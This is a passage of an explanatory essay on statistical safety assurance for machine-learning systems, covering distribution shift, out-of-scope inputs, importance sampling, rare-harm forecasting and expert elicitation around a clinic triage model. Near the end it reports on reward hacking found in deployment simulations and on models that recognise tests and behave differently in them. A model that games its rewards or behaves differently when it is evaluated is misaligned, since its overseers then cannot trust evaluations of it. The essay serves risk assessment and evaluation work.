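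A test gives every case the same weight, while in operation a message counts according to how often it arrives. Let *Q*(*x*) be the probability that the developers' way of sampling picks message *x*, and *P*(*x*) the probability that *x* arrives at the clinic. As before, *w*(*x*) is 1 if the model misses *x*. The gap that remains after any amount of testing is then

$$\sum_x w(x)\,[P(x)-Q(x)]$$

Only messages that the model misses add to this sum. A test with far too few messages about broken bones would still give the right miss rate if the model flags all such messages. But the clinic doesn't know which messages the model misses, so it can't tell which differences between the test and its own patients matter.

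Nobody can fully describe *P* in a complex environment, so Burton and Herd treat every measured rate as dependent on assumptions about *P*. The clinic therefore has to argue separately that its emergencies resemble those in the test. This argument will rest partly on statistics and partly on judgement. Restricting the conditions of use makes it easier. For example, if the clinic accepted only messages typed in English into its own web form, *P* and *Q* could differ in fewer ways.

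### A stop-sign recogniser

Some of these conditions can go into the calculation as numbers. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how, using a component that detects stop signs in a car's camera images. The dangerous failure is a missed sign without any warning that the answer may be wrong. In this example, which uses illustrative figures, the probability of this failure must be at most 0.002, with 99.99% confidence.

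The first step is an ordinary test. The component is meant for public streets in Germany, so the test set consists of 100,000 images from those streets, each containing a stop sign. By the same kind of binomial bound that the clinic used, the component passes if it misses fewer than 149 signs. A component with a true miss rate of 0.002 would miss 200 on average and would very rarely miss fewer than 149.

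This is enough only if the car never leaves the conditions of the test. In practice, it may cross the border into France, and the design of German signs may change. Such inputs are out of scope, and no test can represent all of them, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component misses every out-of-scope sign. If *t* is the upper bound from the test and *o* is the share of out-of-scope inputs, then

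$$\text{rate of missed signs} \le t(1-o)+o$$

With *o* = 0.0005, the rate stays within 0.002 only if *t* is at most (0.002 − 0.0005)/(1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015. The component may now miss only about 106 of the 100,000 signs. The share *o* also grows over time, because signs and streets change while the component stays the same. If *o* reached 0.002, even a component that never missed a German stop sign would fail to meet the target.

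Detection during operation works in the opposite direction. A separate monitor can warn the car that an answer may be wrong, and the car can then slow down or ask the driver to take over. Suppose the component misses about 200 signs in the test and the monitor catches 85 of these misses. That is 43%, but the lower bound at 99.99% confidence is only 30%. The car can also check its position by GPS. If half of the out-of-scope inputs come from outside Germany and the check catches 99% of those, it removes 49.5% of the out-of-scope term. Writing *d* for the monitor's 30% and *g* for the 49.5%, the calculation becomes

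$$\text{rate of missed signs} \le t(1-o-d)+o(1-g)$$

and the highest acceptable *t* rises to about 0.0025.

The last correction is for wrong labels, because the people who record which images contain a stop sign make mistakes. A sign that is hard for a person to see is often hard for the component too, so the assessor can't treat the two kinds of error as unrelated. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a missed sign. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, they add 0.001 to the measured rate, which uses up half the target. To pass the ordinary test, the component must then miss fewer than 64 signs instead of fewer than 149.

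| Included in the calculation | Highest acceptable test bound | The same, if 0.1% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Out-of-scope inputs, all missed | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Monitor that catches 30% of misses | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| GPS check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

Only two inputs to this table, the test bound and the share of misses that the monitor catches, come directly from counting failures. Both counts are valid only for images that represent German streets and that the developers did not use in training. The rate of wrong labels is partly measured, since an assessor can estimate it by having several people label the same images. The out-of-scope share combines expert judgement with records of where cars have driven and how often signs change. The effect of the GPS check also rests on both data and opinion. The table also relies on two deliberately pessimistic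 assumptions, that the component misses every out-of-scope sign and that every wrong label hides a miss.

This mixture makes the 99.99% hard to interpret. If two bounds each hold with 99.99% confidence, both hold with at least 99.98% confidence, so combining them loses little. The experts' estimates are a bigger problem. Kläs and colleagues ask experts to be pessimistic enough to match the stated confidence, but few experts have a record that would show whether they are wrong only once in 10,000 estimates.

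The GPS check is unusual because its effect can be estimated. More advanced detectors compare an input with the test data and raise an alarm if it differs too much. A developer can measure how often such a detector raises false alarms, because plenty of in-scope data is available. But measuring how many out-of-scope inputs it catches would require a representative sample of everything out of scope, which doesn't exist. Kläs and colleagues recommend using these detectors as a last line of defence but doubt that developers should subtract their effect from a failure rate. Burton and Herd have similar doubts, and add that out-of-scope inputs are rare and that it is hard to tell which failures they caused.

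### The same corrections at the clinic

Suppose that 0.5% of the clinic's emergencies are out of scope, perhaps because patients write in a language that the developers never tested or send a photograph of a handwritten note. If the model misses all of them, the bound is

$$0.001 \times 0.995 + 0.005 \approx 0.006$$

This bound is six times the clinic's limit. At 10,000 emergencies a year, it corresponds to 60 misses and about six cases of severe harm. Most of it comes from 50 emergencies a year that the test did not cover, so a longer test of the same kind would hardly lower it. A simple filter that sends photographs and messages in other languages straight to a nurse could lower it more. If the filter caught 90% of those 50 emergencies, the bound would fall to about 0.0015.

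Assuming that the model misses every such emergency is pessimistic, since a model trained on English may also process a good deal of Spanish correctly. If it missed only a fifth of them, the bound would be 0.002. But the clinic has no test results to support that figure, and testing the model on a few hundred labelled Spanish messages would give it better evidence.

The clinic can't yet lower its estimated likelihood of harm to account for a monitor like the one in the car. The test of 3,000 emergencies had no misses, so the clinic can't use it to measure what share of misses a monitor would catch.

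Wrong labels also affect the clinic differently, because its test leaves out any emergencies the doctors overlooked. Suppose they overlooked six while collecting the 3,000, and the model missed the same six. The correct result would then be 6 misses in 3,006, an observed rate of 0.002 with a 95% upper bound of about 0.0039. The doctors would have been wrong about only six of the roughly 57,000 messages they judged ordinary, or about 1 in 10,000. They could easily be that careful and still make enough mistakes to invalidate the clinic's claim.

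The mix of patients may differ too. Suppose the 3,000 test emergencies came from 2,700 adults and 300 children, but 40% of the clinic's emergencies concern children. With no misses in either group, the 95% bound is 0.0011 for adults and 0.0099 for children. Weighting the bounds by the clinic's own mix gives

$$0.6 \times 0.0011 + 0.4 \times 0.0099 \approx 0.0046$$

Each bound may fail in 5% of tests, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 10%, and the combined figure has at least 90% confidence. To have at least 95% confidence in the combined figure by the same method, the clinic would use a 97.5% bound for each group, which gives a combined figure of 0.0057.

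Combining the adult and child results, neither of which included a miss, gives a slightly better bound. The worst miss rates that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no misses in either group are zero for adults and 0.0099 for children. They make the clinic's overall rate about 0.0040, which is a valid 95% bound but still four times the limit. The developers tested enough messages to support the clinic's claim, but too few of them concerned children. If the same 3,000 emergencies had come from 1,800 adults and 1,200 children, the bound would have been 0.0010 again.

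### Reweighting and groups

Statisticians correct an average for a different mix by reweighting it. Suppose the test had found 2 misses among the 2,700 adults and 3 among the 300 children. The plain miss rate is 5 in 3,000, or 0.0017. Children make up 10% of the test and 40% of the clinic's emergencies, so each child's message gets a weight of 4. Each adult's message gets a weight of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. The reweighted miss rate is

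$$\frac{2 \times 0.67 + 3 \times 4}{3000} \approx 0.0044$$

In general, importance weighting gives each message the weight *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). When there are no obvious groups, an analyst can estimate this ratio by training a classifier to tell test messages from new ones. Weighting can't help with a kind of message that never occurs in the test, because there is nothing to weight. Zero misses remain zero under any weights, so the calculation for adults and children used a bound for each group. Weighting by age group also assumes that the clinic's children are like those in the test. If the test's children were mostly teenagers and the clinic's are mostly babies, two age groups are too coarse.

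Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide a system's operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and estimate its reliability separately for each. They then average the estimates, weighted by how often each situation occurs. When the situation is uncertain, they split the evidence according to the probability of each possibility. If there is an 80% chance that it was raining when the system failed, they count 0.8 of a failure under rain and 0.2 under dry conditions.

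A test of the method used a program that finds people and vehicles in images from car cameras. Across all conditions, the program found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, which gives an estimated recall of 0.653. Recall is the share of real cases that a system finds, or 1 minus the miss rate.

| Conditions | People in the images | Found | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 |
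| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 |

The estimates are Bayesian means like the clinic's, so 5 out of 22 gives 6/24. The overall figure is close to the estimate for a clear day but far from the one for a foggy dawn. Even 22 cases are strong evidence of a real difference, because a program with a recall of 0.65 would find five or fewer of 22 people less than once in 10,000 trials. This calculation assumes the 22 cases are independent, but several of the people may have been standing in the same foggy street.

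Herd and colleagues also report that their weighted average has 15 to 25 times as much uncertainty as the pooled estimate, depending on the class of object. They measure this in subjective logic, a notation that records uncertainty separately from belief. The uncertainty in a group of *n* cases is 2/(*n* + 2), so dividing the data into 20 situations and averaging would by itself raise the figure about twentyfold. The ratio shows that the pooled estimate hides how little evidence there is for individual situations, but it does not mean that a confidence interval should be 20 times as wide.

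The method becomes less informative as the number of situations grows, because each situation has fewer test messages. Ten yes-or-no features of a message, such as whether it concerns a child or mentions medication, would divide the clinic's emergencies into 1,024 groups with about three test messages each. After three messages without a miss, the 95% upper bound on a group's miss rate is 0.63. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this problem and two others. Their calculation treats the failure rate within a situation as constant, although performance can change over time, and it leaves out any situation that nobody thought to define.

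### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper is separate software that chooses the groups from data and attaches an error estimate to each of the model's answers. Its developers first list factors that might make an input difficult. For the clinic, these could include message length, the patient's age and the number of spelling mistakes. A decision tree then splits the data by these factors into groups with similar error rates, and the developers use fresh data to calculate an upper bound on each group's error rate. When a new message arrives, the wrapper assigns it to a group and reports that group's bound. A second part of the wrapper estimates the probability that the message is out of scope.

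Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, built wrappers for models that identify types of white blood cell. They had blood samples from 100 healthy donors, each with around 65,000 measured cells or other particles, and used 33 samples for training, 33 for calculating 99% bounds and 34 for testing. They judged the estimates by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. For natural killer cells, the best wrapper scored 0.00429 and a simple one scored 0.00511. For lymphocytes as a whole, the best scored 0.00255 and the simple one 0.00311.

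The wrappers also gave a range for the share of each cell type in a sample. Most ranges included the true share, but some were too narrow. Jöckel and colleagues suspect that this is because cells from the same sample are not independent. The bounds came from 2.3 million measurements, but these came from only 33 people. The clinic would have the same problem with ten messages from each patient.

A wrapper would be useful to the clinic even if its bounds were rough, because messages in the groups with the highest bounds could go straight to a nurse. But confirming that any group meets the clinic's limit would take a lot of data, since an upper bound of 0.001 at 99% confidence requires about 4,600 emergencies in that group without a miss.

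### Detecting a change

Once the model is in use, the clinic will want to know whether its messages still resemble those in the test. Shift detectors compare new inputs with old ones. One detector, SafeML, measures how far the values in a new input are from those in the training data and calculates how often a difference at least as large would arise by chance. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applied SafeML to a model that reads traffic signs for a simulated line of self-driving vehicles. The detector compared the colours of each image with those of training images of the sign the model named, and flagged the image if the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance was below 1% for any colour.

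In one example, the model confused two signs in a very dark image. The detector flagged the image, and the estimated probability that the system was in its most critical state was 54%, compared with about 4% in the trials without a flag. The vehicles could then fall back to a more cautious mode. Arshadizadeh and colleagues list ten cases, of which the detector flagged eight, including two in which the model had read the sign correctly. They acknowledge that the detector sometimes fails to flag an unreliable answer. They concentrated on images that the model had got wrong, so their results don't show what share of errors the detector would catch on the road.

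The size of a change in the inputs may also be a poor guide to how much it matters. If half of the clinic's patients began writing in capital letters, a detector would probably raise an alarm, although the model might still perform well. If twice as many strokes were described only as a numb hand, the miss rate would rise from 0.0010 to 0.0016, as in the earlier example, but a detector that compares whole batches of messages would be very unlikely to detect six extra messages in 10,000.

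### What unlabelled messages can't show

Many methods try to estimate the clinic's miss rate from new messages without asking a doctor which ones were emergencies, but all of them need an assumption about what has changed. To see why, suppose a much cruder model than the clinic's flags every message that mentions the chest and no others. In a labelled test of 1,000 messages, 180 mention the chest, and 90 of these are emergencies. Of the other 820, 10 are emergencies, so the model misses 10 of the 100 emergencies.

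In a new batch of 1,000 unlabelled messages, 260 mention the chest. Perhaps patients from a heart clinic that closed have joined, and messages that mention the chest are just as likely to be emergencies as before. Or perhaps a heatwave has doubled the number of emergencies, and patients still describe them the same way.

| | Flagged emergencies | Missed emergencies | Messages that mention the chest | Miss rate |
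|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled test | 90 | 10 | 180 | 10% |
| New batch, if heart patients joined | 130 | 9 | 260 | 6.5% |
| New batch, if emergencies doubled | 180 | 20 | 260 | 10% |

The unlabelled messages are the same in both cases, so we can't determine which miss rate is right from those messages and the old test alone. Without any assumption, the miss rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, because all the emergencies in the new batch might mention the chest, or none might.

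Suppose we know exactly the old distribution of inputs and labels, and the new distribution of inputs. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy is then determined only if a further assumption fixes the new probability of each label given each input. One common assumption, covariate shift, is that these probabilities have not changed, as with the heart patients. Another, label shift, is that each class still produces the same kinds of input, as with the heatwave. A method that gives the right answer under one assumption will generally give a wrong answer under the other.

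*Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) points out that when different changes produce the same inputs, even unlimited labelled data from before the change and unlimited unlabelled data from after it can't distinguish them. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about methods that give a set of possible answers instead of one: a useful guarantee for every class requires either labels from the new setting or a restriction on how labels there relate to inputs.

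The choice of assumption makes a large difference on real data too. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. They lowered the customers' recorded listening either by including more customers who really did listen less or by simulating a software fault that replaced the activity of half the customers with zeros. They then estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, with importance weighting and with optimal transport. Importance weighting assumes covariate shift. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones and keeps the old labels, which makes sense if only the recording has changed.

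| Average error in the estimated F1 score | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Software fault | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right, but did worse than assuming no change when its assumption was wrong. When both changes happened together, assuming no change was better than either method. Leest and colleagues therefore recommend recording what the software does to the data, such as whether it failed to find a customer's history, so that engineers can reproduce the fault on old data with known labels. The clinic could face the same problem if an update to its web form cut off the ends of long messages. Patients would seem to be writing shorter messages, when in fact the model was no longer receiving the last line of a repeat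 prescription request, where a patient had mentioned chest pain.

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) lists some other methods that require the user to know roughly which features have changed or how common each label now is. Garg and colleagues use the model's own confidence instead. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of test inputs above it equals the model's accuracy on the test. Their estimate of the new accuracy is the share of new inputs above the same threshold. On most of their image and text data, the average errors of these estimates ranged from 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points. When the new images included kinds of object absent from training, such as unfamiliar types of animal, the average errors of their best version ranged from about 7 to 18 points.

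Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, improved several such methods by adjusting the confidence scores separately for each class. Over three image classification tasks, this reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 6.6 to 5.8 percentage points, and in estimated sensitivity (recall) from 20 to 15 points. A hospital could use estimates like these to detect that a model for skin lesions works badly with its cameras. But they are too inaccurate to check the clinic's limit, which is a miss rate of 0.1%, because an error of 15 points is 150 times that limit.

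Labels from the clinic itself would remove most of the need for assumptions. Herd and colleagues describe running a model in "shadow mode", where it processes real inputs but its outputs have no effect. The clinic could do this while its nurses continued to read every message and doctors checked which ones were emergencies. It would collect 3,000 emergencies in less than four months, with children and out-of-scope messages included as often as they occur in real use. If the model missed none of them, and the emergencies were independent, the clinic would have a bound of 0.0010 for its own pattern of use during those months. It would still have to assume that the rest of the year is similar, though a trial from January to April would include few cases of heatstroke.

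## Estimating harms too rare to appear in tests

A full year in shadow mode would give the clinic only 10,000 emergencies, enough to check a limit of one miss per 1,000 but not a much stricter one. The company that sells the model to 100 clinics has to consider a million emergencies a year. At a rate of one miss per 100,000, the model would miss about ten of them. It would take about 300,000 emergencies without a miss to support a limit that low by direct testing.

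An assessor can estimate the likelihood of a rare harm by testing on inputs where it is more common and correcting the estimate for that choice of inputs, by extrapolating from the worst results of a smaller test, or by asking experts. Each method relies on an assumption to make up for the missing data.

### Sampling where errors are more common

Suppose a retrained version of the model now flags some of the two kinds of emergency that the model missed in an earlier example: strokes described only as a numb hand, and chest pain mentioned in the last line of a prescription request. An ordinary test would contain hardly any such messages, so the company fills half of a 1,000-message test with them. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The weights *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), which earlier corrected a test with too few children, now undo a distortion that the company introduced on purpose:

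$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,w(x_i)$$

Here the *n* test messages come from *Q*, and *w* is again 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise.

| Kind of emergency | Share in use | Share in test | Weight | Tested | Missed | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numb hand only | 0.0006 | 0.25 | 0.0024 | 250 | 100 | 0.24 |
| Chest pain in last line | 0.0004 | 0.25 | 0.0016 | 250 | 50 | 0.08 |
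| All others | 0.9990 | 0.50 | 1.998 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted misses add up to 0.32, so the estimated miss rate is 0.32/1,000, or 0.00032. If that is the true rate, an ordinary test of 1,000 emergencies has a 73% chance of finding no misses, and would need more than 500,000 emergencies to estimate the rate as precisely as the weighted test does.

That precision applies only to the two kinds of message the company thought of. Suppose the model also misses every patient with sepsis who writes only about feeling shivery, and that these patients make up another 5 in 10,000 emergencies. The true miss rate is then 0.00082. There is a 78% chance that the 500 ordinary messages in the test include none from such a patient, and the estimate then stays at 0.00032. If they include one, that single miss, with a weight of about 2, raises the estimate to 0.0023. The estimates are right on average over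 many tests, but any one of them is likely to be far too low or far too high.

If the company had filled the whole test with the two suspected kinds, the estimates would be wrong even on average, and repeated tests would give similar wrong answers. *Q* must therefore give some probability to every input that can occur in use and cause an error. Even then, finding no misses in the 500 ordinary messages only shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate among other emergencies is below about 0.006. The developers' original test of 3,000 would give a tighter bound if the retrained model also passed it.

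The weights can be wrong too. At a clinic where numb-hand strokes are twice as common, the estimate should be 0.00056. The company also needs 250 real examples of each kind. A single clinic would receive about six numb-hand messages a year, and a hundred clinics would receive about 600, but someone would have to be able to pick them out. A developer who invents examples instead has to show that they are as hard for the model as real ones.

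### Rare answers from language models

The same formula works when the model's answer, rather than the user's message, is sampled at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) keeps each request fixed and estimates the probability that a randomly sampled answer will be harmful. Here *x* is an answer, *P* is its probability under the original model, and *Q* is its probability under an altered version that gives harmful answers more often. Anyone with access to both models' weights can calculate these probabilities, because a language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next.

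Ideally, the altered version would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original gives them. Nobody can build that version directly, so Angell and colleagues searched for the closest one they could make. To avoid missing harmful answers, they could blend in the original model's word probabilities, so that every answer the original might give remained possible.

Researchers tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its likeliest next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random word choices, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Importance sampling produced estimates similar to those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would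 contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

The comparison left out requests for which brute force found no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, so it provides little evidence about much smaller probabilities. For one request to a model called Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion. For the most harmful of 25 rewordings of that request, it was 1.5 in 1,000. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when thousands of people ask in their own words.

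Another language model labelled the answers as harmful or harmless, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. These mistakes distort the estimated rate more as the harm gets rarer. If a judge wrongly labelled 1 in 1,000 harmless answers as harmful, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would look about eleven times as high.

### Approaching a rare event in steps

Outside assessors often can't see a model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses subset simulation, which needs only prompts and responses. The method breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones, which are easier to estimate.

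The clinic's model gives each message a score, and flags it if the score is high enough. A tester could start with 1,000 emergencies and keep the 100 with the lowest scores. The tester would then generate 1,000 more that follow the original distribution but score no higher than those 100, and again keep the lowest 100. Suppose that after three such rounds, 40% of the newest messages score too low to be flagged. The estimated miss rate is

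$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.0004$$

This method works only if severity comes in degrees, so that a tester can tell which harmless results are close to harmful ones. It can also miss some ways harm can happen. Descriptions of strokes may get lower scores as they become vaguer, but an emergency described in an unfamiliar dialect might score 0.01 without resembling any message with a middling score.

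Eshra and colleagues estimated the probability of two costly behaviours, excessively long answers and repetitive ones, using as few as 200 evaluations. They tested ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but measured only answer length for the commercial models. Their prompts came from an artificial distribution built from another language model's vocabulary, and the results varied substantially with the choice of that model. They describe their probabilities as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The probabilities are useful for comparing models, but a clinic couldn't use them to calculate expected harm.

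### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A trial of 1,000 queries may produce no harmful answer even if a few of the queries had a small chance of producing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured that chance for each query and used the highest values to forecast the risk of harmful answers across many more queries.

Their forecasts rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many values. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value tends to follow one of three families of distribution, even if we know little about the distribution of ordinary values. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel family, applies once they have converted each query's probability *p* into a score ψ = −log(−log *p*). If *S*(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then for high scores

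$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The method fits this straight line, defined by *a* and *b*, to the ten highest scores in the trial and extends it to rarer queries. As a result, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest expected probability by the same factor, which is two-thirds in the invented example below.

| Number of queries | Base-10 logarithm of highest probability | Highest probability |
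|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 0.017 |

Small differences in the trial can greatly change the forecast. If the highest probability among 1,000 queries had been 0.00003 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been about 0.003 instead of 0.017.

To measure the error, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4, or a factor of 250, for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the worst ten. The first method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the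 true value 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of several thousand on average. A forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is, and this happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Larger trials gave more accurate forecasts. With 900 requests, 86% of the forecasts for 90,000 requests were within a factor of ten. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, because calculating that takes little compute. In a smaller experiment that sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was a factor of 1.5.

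Small probabilities also add up over many queries, even if no single query looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer. Their forecasts from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 on the same scale, or a factor of 20.

The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the trial, and Jones and colleagues did not test them on queries from a different one. People who want harmful answers may change their requests after seeing what the model refuses. The line used to extrapolate from the trial may also bend. If one kind of query occurs once in 50,000 and almost always produces a harmful answer, the forecast would be far too low, and the ten worst of 1,000 queries would probably not reveal the problem.

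The company that sells the clinic's model could try the same approach with the model's scores, using the ten lowest among 3,000 emergencies to estimate the lowest among a million. This 333-fold extrapolation is within the range that Jones and colleagues tested, but they used generated queries to chatbots. The company would first have to check the method on its own messages, perhaps by forecasting the lowest score among 100,000 old emergencies from a sample of 1,000.

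### Replaying old conversations

Developers with many users can also build realistic tests from past conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method the company has started to use alongside its other safety checks. Researchers take recent conversations with an existing model, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. They count how often the replies show each kind of bad behaviour.

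In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared such predictions with what happened after release. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, with another language model as the judge. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of behaviour before looking at the results. Across three releases, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91.

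A high correlation is easy to get when some behaviours are much more common than others, so Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with simpler predictions. When a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while a test made up of difficult prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. It was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and these larger changes are the ones a developer most needs to know about before a release.

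The simulation's largest error was in predicting "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training rewards instead of doing what its developers intended. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that didn't behave as they would in a live conversation. Changes in what users wrote contributed less to the errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

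Replaying conversations also helps with models that recognise tests and behave differently in them. In the simulation, models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in real use and far less often than in traditional evaluations.

The method still needs a large sample. Williams and colleagues set the lowest rate they expected to detect at about 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a service that answers a billion messages a day could produce 30,000 cases of a behaviour daily. Their data also left out business customers, programmers who connect to the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so they could miss even a common behaviour if it occurs mainly in those uses.

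The clinic could replay last year's messages through a new version of its model. This would show which emergencies the new version missed, but not whether a nurse would have found them in time or what would have happened to the patients.

### Asking experts for a range

The clinic has to rely largely on judgement to estimate that a missed emergency has a 0.1 probability of causing severe harm. Nobody can run an experiment in which patients wait for help they urgently need, and the clinic has too few past cases to calculate the probability from its records. Risk analysts in other industries, including nuclear power, have long used structured interviews with experts to estimate such probabilities.

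*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a procedure called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasons with each other and revise their answers privately. An analyst combines the results. For each quantity, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. A doctor at the clinic might answer 0.1, 0.02, 0.3 and 80%. Letting experts state their own confidence, instead of requiring a 95% range from everyone, is meant to reduce overconfidence. The analyst fits a probability distribution to each set of answers so that one doctor's 80% range can be compared with another's 95% range.

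Analysts use calibration questions to check whether experts' ranges contain the true value as often as the experts say they will. The questions are about things that the experts don't know but the analyst can look up, such as how many patients with a certain diagnosis a hospital admitted last year. If a doctor gives 90% ranges for 20 such quantities, about 18 should contain the true value. If only 11 do, the doctor's ranges are much too narrow, since a well-calibrated person would do that badly less than once in 10,000 times. Some analysts give more weight to experts who do well on these questions. Murray and colleagues used simple calibration exercises as training but weighted their experts equally. A doctor who is well calibrated on hospital admissions may still be poorly calibrated on missed strokes, because the doctor will have had far less feedback on them.

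The estimate also depends on how an analyst combines experts' answers. Suppose three doctors estimate the chance that the clinic's safeguards fail after a miss and the chance that an uncaught miss leads to severe harm.

| | Safeguards fail | Severe harm if uncaught | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Doctor B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Doctor C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.23 | 0.4 | 0.107 |

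Multiplying the two averages gives 0.093, but the average of the products is 0.107, because doctors who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the other. Murray and colleagues preserve this kind of correlation by simulation. In each run, a computer picks one expert at random and draws every quantity from that expert's distributions. Thousands of runs give a distribution for the final risk that reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among experts. The average of 0.107 alone would not show that doctor A's estimate is ten times doctor C's.

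Experts also review each other's work, but a reviewer may accept a number because it looks plausible. To check for this, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but spotting a badly wrong estimate is easier than producing a good one, and the test involved only one reviewer.

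### Bayesian networks

Once experts have estimated the separate steps, the analyst has to represent how the steps depend on each other. A Bayesian network does this with a diagram of events, in which arrows show direct influences, and a probability for each event given the events that influence it. At the clinic, vague wording might influence both the model and the nurse. Suppose 2% of emergencies are vaguely worded.

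| | Vague message | Clear message |
|---|---|---|
| Share of emergencies | 2% | 98% |
| Model misses it | 4% | 0.02% |
| Nurse overlooks it | 60% | 4% |

Of all emergencies, the model misses about 1 in 1,000 and the nurse overlooks about 5%. But the nurse overlooks 49% of the messages that the model misses, because about 80% of those messages are vague. This is close to the half assumed earlier. If a fifth of the patients whose messages both overlook then suffer severe harm, the probability that a miss by the model leads to severe harm is 0.49 × 0.2, or about 0.1, which matches the clinic's figure.

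The network helps the experts because a doctor can more easily judge how a nurse would handle a vague message than estimate the combined effect of all the steps. It is also easier to update: if clearer questions on a new web form halved the share of vague messages, the clinic could change that number and recalculate the rest. But a network includes only the influences someone has drawn. If nurses also overlook more messages on busy nights, when patients write in a hurry, this network would still understate the chance that both fail.

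### Models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Attackers who use AI choose their targets and adapt to defences, so there is no stable pattern of use from which to sample. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied expert judgement and Bayesian networks to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Their estimate of the expected damage per year has the same form as the clinic's estimate of harm:

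$$\text{damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

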